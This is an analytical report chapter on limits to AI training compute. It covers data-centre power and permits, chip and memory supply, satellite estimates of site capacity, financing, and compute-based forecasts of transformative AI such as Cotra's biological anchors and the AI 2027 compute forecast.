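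Building a full-sized power station takes longer than installing mobile turbines. Lockwood reports in *AI datacenters* that the utility Entergy is to build three gas-fired plants, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, for Meta's Louisiana site by 2028, at a cost of $3.2 billion. According to Epoch AI's June list, the site's first computing capacity was due at the start of 2028.

Turbines and backup generators also need air-quality permits. American law puts heavy permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Diesel generators for a gigawatt site could reach that limit within hours, so operators use them only as a backup. Gas turbines are cleaner but still need approval. At Colossus 1, the operator had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs at one point showed 35. For Colossus 2, the operator put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi,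 possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Some states have also begun to consider limits on data centres, which a later section discusses.

Construction times vary widely. The first cluster at Colossus 2 was running eight months after land clearing began, but the site already had a building for the chips. New Carlisle took 16 months. In May 2026, its next 14 buildings had some foundations and a substation. Epoch AI expects them to start running in March 2028, because the earlier buildings took 22 months from the same stage.

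### Whether power or chips will run out first

Pilz and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that power would probably become the main limit. They estimated that a single system in 2030 would need two million chips, between 1% and 27% of that year's production, and 9 gigawatts of power, far more than any existing industrial site used. They thought 2 gigawatts feasible in 2028, but expected a 9-gigawatt site to face severe problems with permits, equipment and perhaps local opposition. In 2024 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had also doubted that the United States could build five-gigawatt clusters fast enough, though it thought the country would need them within five years. The international scientific report on AI safety by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) named energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

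The 2026 evidence for this view is that companies have made great efforts to get power, and that most of their planned on-site generation does not yet exist. The amount of power needed is also rising fast. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, each year's new chips will need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's.

The main reason to think chips are the bottleneck is the memory shortage, which new factories will take years to relieve. The Colossus 2 data centre, by contrast, reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents sixteen months after land clearing began.

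Developers can also afford to pay a lot for electricity. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, most of it for servers and networking. Entergy's gas plants cost about $1.4 billion per gigawatt. Tripling the cost of generators would add less than 10% to the cost of the whole project. A developer short of power can therefore pay for mobile turbines or outbid other customers, although money may not help much if a permit is refused.

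The two sides are partly talking about different limits. A memory shortage restricts the total number of AI chips in the world, though one very rich company could still buy enough for a record cluster. Local power restricts how many chips can run in one place, even when chips are plentiful. For total computing capacity, memory looks like the tighter limit through 2027 and probably 2028. The memory shortage also gives power companies time to catch up. Power could well become the tighter limit around 2030, if new memory factories have opened by then and the largest sites are heading for 9 gigawatts.

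A forecaster can watch for signs of a shortage of power or of chips. Large numbers of finished chips stored in warehouses for lack of a power connection would suggest that power is short, and completed data-centre halls with electricity but no servers would suggest that chips are.

Total generation capacity is less of an obstacle in the United States and China than elsewhere. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of generation capacity in the United States and 2.5% in China, compared with about half in France and 90% in Britain.

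### Training across several sites

A company that cannot get enough power in one place can spread a training run over several of its own sites. Each site usually holds at least one complete copy of the model, so the heavy traffic between the parts of a copy stays within the site. The sites exchange only their updates to the model.

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each step produces a two-byte correction for every parameter. After each step, the sites would have to send each other 2 terabytes, which would take 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits per second. If the computing in each step takes 20 seconds, the exchange makes training 8% slower, or less if the sites begin sending before they have finished computing. The expensive part is the link's capacity. Distance itself adds very little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical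 fibre in about five thousandths of a second.

Google DeepMind has trained models, including Gemini 1.0, across several campuses, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. The newsletter article *Data Centers 2026*, from Data Center Richness, describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry and points to Google's groups of sites around Omaha and Columbus. But in June 2026 Epoch AI said that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only at scales smaller than the largest training runs.

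Multi-site training runs may be rare partly because developers have not needed them much. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned system consistently had about ten times the computing speed that the largest known training run required. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in 2027 would need around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and guessed that training at a single site would remain the norm until then. On its June 2026 list, a single site first passes that size in November 2027, when Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million. The operator would have to devote more than 70% of the site to one run, a large share to take from paying users and smaller experiments. A delay of a few months at Cedar Rapids would make a multi-site run more attractive.

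Linking sites could raise the limit substantially. OpenAI uses both Abilene, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, with 0.77 million. If it had all of both sites and could connect them, it would have 75% more computing power for one run than at Abilene alone. Linking sites also lets a company use smaller amounts of spare power in different regions, but it does not ease a shortage of chips or reduce the total electricity needed. The total capacity that one developer can connect is therefore probably a better guide to the limit on training than the power available at the largest site. Training over many small clusters is technically harder and matters mainly for government control, which a later section covers.

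### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Much of what outsiders know about these sites comes from satellite images and local permits. Epoch AI looks for buildings with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation nearby, a combination that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse. It then counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. Almost all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling reveals roughly how much power the computers can use:

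IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI infers which chips the owner was probably installing at the time and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power.

At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies almost the same capacity under standard conversions. Colossus 2 provided a second check. Images in September 2025 showed 121 chillers there, enough for about 200 megawatts, and a company filing later described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips with 210 megawatts of power for computing.

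Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment depends on identifying that equipment correctly. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. Amazon's standard buildings, like those at New Carlisle, have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI relied partly on an interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. It dates the opening of later buildings from the state of their roofs and generators.

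Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling model alone could be wrong by a factor of two, although where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. Having several sources helps, as at Abilene, where six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building and Epoch AI settled on 147. For record-holding sites, it expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 in 80% of cases, and its estimates of the opening date to be within three months. If the estimate is 770,000 H100-equivalents, as it is for Meta's Prometheus, the true figure could easily be 600,000 or a million. Such estimates are accurate enough to measure a trend in which capacity more than triples each year, but not to show which of several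 similar sites is largest.

Permits reveal plans before construction is visible in images. The projection of 1,925 megawatts for New Carlisle in 2028 comes from an air-quality permit filed in May 2026. But companies can change their plans, and some install much less backup power than the site needs at its peak, so the number of generators in a permit can be an unreliable guide to the site's peak demand. Other analysts would find parts of this work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately.

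By December 2026, Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller sites, which are harder to find. A later section covers sites that their owners have tried to hide. Images cannot show who is renting a site's chips, or whether the chips are training one large model or serving millions of users, even when the site's capacity is well measured.

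## From world chip supply to the largest training run

The compute in a training run depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip actually delivers. Take a million H100-equivalents, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3×10^27 FLOP

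The speed of 10^15 is the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the same run would come to 6×10^27. Two analysts' estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two just because they assumed different number formats.

The largest published estimates are well below this. Grok 4, still the largest known run in Epoch AI's July 2026 summary, used a sixth of the compute in the example. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 comes next after Grok 3, at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. There appears to be no published estimate for any of the strongest closed models of 2026, so outsiders now know more about the chips that could have trained those models than about the training runs.

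A larger run also doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### How developers divide the world's chips

Some of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation lagged sales by three months, and about 12 million if it lagged by six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20% to 30% of the H100-equivalents that were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026).

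Newer figures are consistent with that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Anthropic at 1.19 million and SpaceXAI at 0.62 million. Together, they had 3.55 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Meta's frontier laboratory about 1 million, but both estimates are imprecise, and DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

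Ownership is a poor guide to these shares. Five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran products such as recommendation systems. Meta uses many of its chips to select which advertisements and posts to show people.

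A laboratory then has to divide its chips among several uses. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference for users and R&D. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained that developers want to be sure of their methods before they commit to a long and costly run.

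Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI gave one final run a third of its research compute at the end of 2025:

1.74 million × ½ × ⅓ = 290,000 H100-equivalents

On the same assumptions as before, OpenAI's chips for the run would do about 9×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, using less than 2% of the world's working AI chips. If OpenAI had instead put 80% of its chips into the run, the total would have been about 4×10^27 FLOP. It could make that change far faster than a memory maker can build a factory, but it would have to turn away customers and halt most experiments. The largest training run could therefore keep growing for a while after chip production slowed, or stall during a production boom.

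Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. It puts demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. To estimate supply, it assumes that Kimi K2.6, a large open model, runs on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Those chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million when each request includes 128,000 tokens of input, as it may when an AI agent works through a large body of code.

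These demand figures are rough because they rest on Google's token counts, reported usage at a few technology companies, and guesses about the size of the models involved. Supply for agents may also be growing faster than 3.4-fold, given the 4.6-fold rise that Epoch AI measured later in 2026. But even a 4.6-fold rise is less than half the estimated growth in demand, and other evidence also suggests a shortage. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A shortage makes a big training run more expensive in lost sales, but it also brings in the revenue that pays for the next set of chips.

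### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2×10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's training run. Epoch AI calculated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
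| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, several regions | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips available for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | Minimum delays in current hardware | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate the power needed for the 2030 run, the researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, the switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would have to grow about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. They expected American data centres to have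 about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The largest company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to training, which would give it 8 gigawatts for training.

They assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, that one laboratory would hold 10% to 40% of the stock, and that a run would last two to nine months. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9×10^29 FLOP. They again assumed that 80% of a laboratory's compute could go to training. This share follows if serving a model takes about as much compute as training it and each year's model takes four times as much as the last, because the laboratory then spends four units training the new model for every unit it spends serving the old one.

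Data limits the size of a training run because a larger model needs more examples to make good use of its size. Developers usually scale the model and the data by the same factor, so 30 times the data supports 900 times the compute. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds about 500 trillion, so text alone would allow a run of about 8×10^28 FLOP. Images and video might triple the data supply and allow runs ten times as large. These estimates exclude text written by AI models, which could extend the supply much further if its quality is high enough.

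Latency is the delay that remains however many chips a developer buys. A model's layers must run one after another, and each batch of examples cannot be processed until the corrections from the previous batch have been made. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to how much the model learns per step. Latency therefore limits the size of a training run, though this limit is far higher than the others.

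The researchers concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 under all four limits combined. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. They did not forecast that anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

Several of the study's inputs have since grown faster than it assumed. Epoch AI now expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, close to the level the 2024 study expected in 2030. The study also estimated that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would need about 100 million for one laboratory to get that many. If the world stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, sales that year were about 13 million. If sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later.

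The order of the limits looks wrong for now, because memory chips are scarcer than power, though that could reverse by 2030. The assumption that 80% of a laboratory's compute could go to training also looks high for normal practice, given how much OpenAI spends on inference and experiments. Nobody can check the forecast against actual training runs, because the record of known runs stops at Grok 4 in mid-2025. Growth of about threefold a year from Grok 4 would be enough to reach 2×10^29 by the end of 2030, so a forecaster could expect a clear slowdown from the past rate of fivefold a year and still think that run feasible.

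### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In his April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027, Romeo Dean predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in chip output to about 1.65-fold a year. Better designs would raise performance per chip 1.35-fold a year, bringing total growth to about 2.25-fold a year. He expected the leading company's share of the world's compute to rise to between 15% and 20%, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents.

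The first year and a half allows a partial check. Where Dean gives two figures for spending, the table shows both.

| Quantity | AI 2027 forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 52 million sold, if the stock grows 2.6-fold |
| Leading company's average in 2025 | 1 million | About 0.9 million at OpenAI, if it grew steadily |
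| Its compute spending in 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16 billion reported for OpenAI |
| Its compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion planned by OpenAI |
| Largest run finished by May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Largest known run 5×10^26, published that summer |

The forecast of total supply has held up well and was, if anything, a little low. From about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the stock would only have to double in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million, so even a marked slowdown in memory production might not prevent that. OpenAI's plans also match his forecast that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts in December 2027. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for that year, though a company's plan is much weaker evidence than a finished building.

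The predicted training runs look too large, or at least too early. Dean predicted that the leading company would finish runs of 4×10^27 FLOP by February 2026 and 2×10^28 by March 2027. A secret run may have reached the first figure. But he assumed that the company would use 40% of its compute for training runs and 30% for serving customers in 2025, while OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference alone. He also expected the customers' share to fall to 13% by late 2027, as the company kept its best models for its own research. So far in 2026, demand has pushed toward a larger share instead. Dean called his production estimates "uncertain but informed" and his division of compute within the company a best guess. The evidence so far supports his greater confidence in the production estimates.

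### When the leaders' share can rise no further

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew about threefold in 2025. A laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the total rises. Epoch AI illustrates this with two laboratories that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as world production.

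Production would then have to quadruple every year for the laboratories' computing power to keep growing at its old rate. If computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, as it did between 2023 and 2025, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, because even constant spending would add chips every year, and the chips would keep improving.

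Analysts expect investment by the large cloud companies to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then barely grow through 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If spending levels off that way, yearly sales of computing power would grow only about as fast as chips improve, perhaps 1.5-fold a year. But analysts' forecasts for 2029 deserve little weight, because their recent forecasts have been far too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, as The Next Web (2026) reported using figures compiled by Reuters.

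### Longer lead times and longer runs

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would slow even if investors stayed willing to pay, because each tenfold increase adds roughly a year of lead time. A laboratory that spends less than $30 million can rent chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre that costs a few billion takes one to two years. Investments of $10 billion to $30 billion require very large sites and power stations, which take two to three years. At $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

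These delays matter because Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase compute in stages. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn, so investors pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see the revenue, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last. If compute spending kept growing about 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Accounting for lengthening lead times, Edelman and Ho moved the date to about 2035. This forecast covers a laboratory's whole stock of compute. Edelman and Ho thought that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of that stock.

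They raised objections to their own argument: xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, a government could push projects through faster, and the added delay might be only four months per tenfold increase. Events since then support the argument only in part. The memory shortage is the kind of delay they described, including the four or five years that suppliers say they need. But the argument assumes that investors wait for results, and they have not. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion.

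The length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year, is another source of growth that may soon run out. Epoch AI calculated when a longer run stops being worthwhile. Starting earlier gives a run more computing time but ties it to older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length d is proportional to

d × e^(−gd)

This is largest when d = 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in methods would shorten the best length, to less than six months at sixfold a year.

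If training compute has been growing fivefold a year and runs stop getting longer, growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4) unless developers add chips faster. They could do so, for example, by joining more sites together or adding newly delivered chips partway through a run.

### Who pays for the chips

The companies that buy most of the chips are close to spending all the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests, at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's already had, and Microsoft's would not until 2028. If both trends continued for two more years after that, the five companies would be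 spending almost twice their operating cash flow and would have to fund nearly half their capital spending from other sources.

The hyperscalers have begun to raise outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. All five companies remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. They don't have to stop building, but further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds faster than a company spending its own cash.

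Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how much lenders are willing to finance, using Anthropic's building programme as an example. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, especially since the lenders, with Broadcom, intend to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier laboratories through 2028.

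That evidence is weaker than it appears from the total, because most of the lenders were not relying on Anthropic alone. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave conditional support to the data-centre leases. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest part covered by it. The arrangement can grow as long as suppliers are willing to back their own customers' debts and leases. If a large laboratory stopped paying, those suppliers would take losses just as demand for their chips fell.

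The better answer to worries about financing is that the laboratories have found paying customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Its compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to a reported $6 billion in the second. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. That is nearly $40 billion a year, less than Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. The report also puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Some of that money went on higher prices rather than more chips, but the laboratories' spending was not slowing in late 2026.

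## How forecasters turn training compute into a date

Forecasters who use compute to predict a date compare the compute needed to train a transformative AI system with the compute a developer could use in one training run in a given year. Nobody knows how much a transformative system needs, so they spread their probability over a wide range of amounts. The chance of transformative AI by 2030, for example, is the probability that the amount needed is no greater than the amount available by 2030.

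Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so forecasters adjust for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since then, a training run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 10^28 FLOP of effective compute.

### An invented example

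Suppose that the largest training run in 2025 uses 5×10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's. Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. By 2030 it reaches

5×10^26 × 15^5 ≈ 3.8×10^32 FLOP

A forecaster's best guess is that transformative AI needs 10^32 FLOP with 2025 methods. She gives this guess a standard deviation of 2.5 powers of ten, so she sees about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 3×10^29 and 3×10^34. The supply in 2030 is 0.58 powers of ten above her best guess, or 0.23 standard deviations, which on a normal curve gives a 59% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

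She then learns that growth in training compute will halve to 2.5-fold a year from 2027. The supply in 2030 will be an eighth of what she expected, so her probability falls to 45%. A second forecaster has the same best guess but a standard deviation of 5. The same news lowers his probability from 55% to 47%. He spreads his probability over a very wide range of possible requirements, so he puts little of it on the narrow band between the old supply figure and the new one.

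The less a forecaster knows about how much compute is needed, the less hardware news should change his probability for a given year. But the median date slips by about ten months whether he knows more or less, so reporting only the median hides the difference in how much the probabilities change.

The second forecaster's numbers imply a 14% chance that 5×10^26 FLOP was already enough for transformative AI in 2025, but nobody built it that year. If he rules out those low values and rescales the rest, the news lowers his estimate from 47% to 39%. With the same correction, the first forecaster's estimate falls from 58% to 44%, so the news still changes his estimate only a little over half as much as hers.

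### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra used comparisons with living things to estimate how much compute is needed to train transformative AI. She counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow about ten times as fast, according to AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She put most of her probability on a comparison with the human brain, which she turned into a training requirement in four steps.

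She began with the brain's computing speed. Her median estimate was 10^15 FLOP per second, which she raised to 10^16 because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. Next, she estimated the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they ran, and she judged from human speech and reaction times that a model would need to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. These figures gave her about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

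The third step was data. Experiments with smaller networks suggested that the number of training examples should grow as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, which works out at about 10^13 examples. The last step was the horizon length, meaning how long a model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, but one that learns to run research projects might wait months. Her formula multiplies these quantities:

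training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per second, H is the horizon in seconds, and K × P^α is the number of examples for a model with P parameters. Multiplying the medians above gives 10^16 × 10^13 × H, or 10^29 × H. When she combined the full probability distributions, she got about ten times that. Her median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the length of the horizon, which was her largest source of uncertainty.

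She split the brain comparison into three horizon ranges, added three other anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Assumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Same, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Same, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
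| Lifetime | Compute a brain uses by age 32, about 10^24 FLOP, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Evolution | Compute of all animal brains over evolution, about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are too low | 10% |

The lifetime anchor got little weight because it implied that someone could probably have built transformative AI already.

*Transformative AI and Compute* sets out Cotra's three assumptions about the supply of compute. She assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement by 2100. She explained how a 144-fold gain could happen in about 20 years: a factor of three from better transistors, six from chips designed for deep learning, and three factors of two from cheaper production as chip designs stabilise. She expected developers to spend about $1 billion on the largest run in 2025 and to double that every two years,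 up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based this cap on a comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. For algorithms, she assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Together, these rates mean effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year from 2025.

The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Strictly, these are the chances that some developer could afford the training run. Developers might lack suitable data, or they might find a cheaper route, such as a system that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Cotra guessed that such considerations roughly cancelled out, rounded her median to 2050, and thought medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

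### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds rose from 15:85 to 35:65, which implies that she considered what she had learned about three times more probable in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 than in one where it does not.

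Her main reason, which had little to do with chips, was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research. In 2020 she had imagined a system able to do nearly all the work people do remotely, including science. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, the work would take only one year. Programming also looked learnable from short tasks with quick feedback, so she gave more weight to short horizons.

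She also made one large correction to her hardware estimate, because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed. If the amount of compute a developer can afford grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gain means that any given training run becomes affordable about two and a half years earlier.

Commenters noticed that Cotra's new numbers implied almost a 4% chance of transformative AI in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that developers could not keep raising spending so fast. If spending tens of billions of dollars per training run had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, inputs would grow more slowly and each further year would add less probability. A commenter answered that such a sharp drop made sense only for someone very sure that the slowdown would come right around 2040.

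### What became of the inputs

Enough time has passed to check some of Cotra's assumptions. The later growth rates below come from *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which draws on Epoch AI's data.

| Input | Cotra in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4×10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP (largest known) |
| Growth in spending on a run | 1.4-fold a year from 2025 | About 2.5-fold a year |
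| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3-fold a year | About threefold a year |

The forecast in the first row was very close, probably because two errors cancelled out. At the corrected hardware price, $1 billion would have bought about 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4 used. Developers seem to have spent much less on a single run than she expected.

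Cotra's most consequential error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on research by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that efficiency has in fact improved faster for frontier AI, because a hard task leaves more room for better methods. Even a 16-month halving time would have implied an efficiency gain of only about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The newer estimates are also uncertain, as a later section explains.

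The date depends heavily on the growth rates. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would have reduced a short-horizon requirement of 10^31 FLOP to 2.5×10^30 by 2025. Starting from a run of 4×10^26 FLOP, effective compute would reach the reduced requirement in about 2035 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in 2028 if it grew 15-fold a year.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting only Cotra's estimates of growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency would have brought her forecast close to those many people make today. This supports her method of breaking the problem into parts. It is weaker evidence for her anchors, because nobody has yet built transformative AI and measured how much compute it took, and the corrected forecast may share the mistakes of current ones.

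### Objections to compute-centred forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the method altogether. He distrusted comparisons with biology and expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, something else would probably succeed first. So far, no new method has displaced the scaling of neural networks. Yudkowsky was arguing for an earlier date than Cotra's, and most forecasts have since moved earlier, but they moved because deep learning improved faster than she expected.

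In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard. He argued that the anchors can still show that some dates are hard to defend, even if they cannot pick out a single year. Anyone who thought transformative AI impossible this century, for instance, would have to explain why even more compute than Cotra's brain-based estimates call for would not be enough. The record only partly supports this defence, because the model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by the date that is now the typical median forecast.

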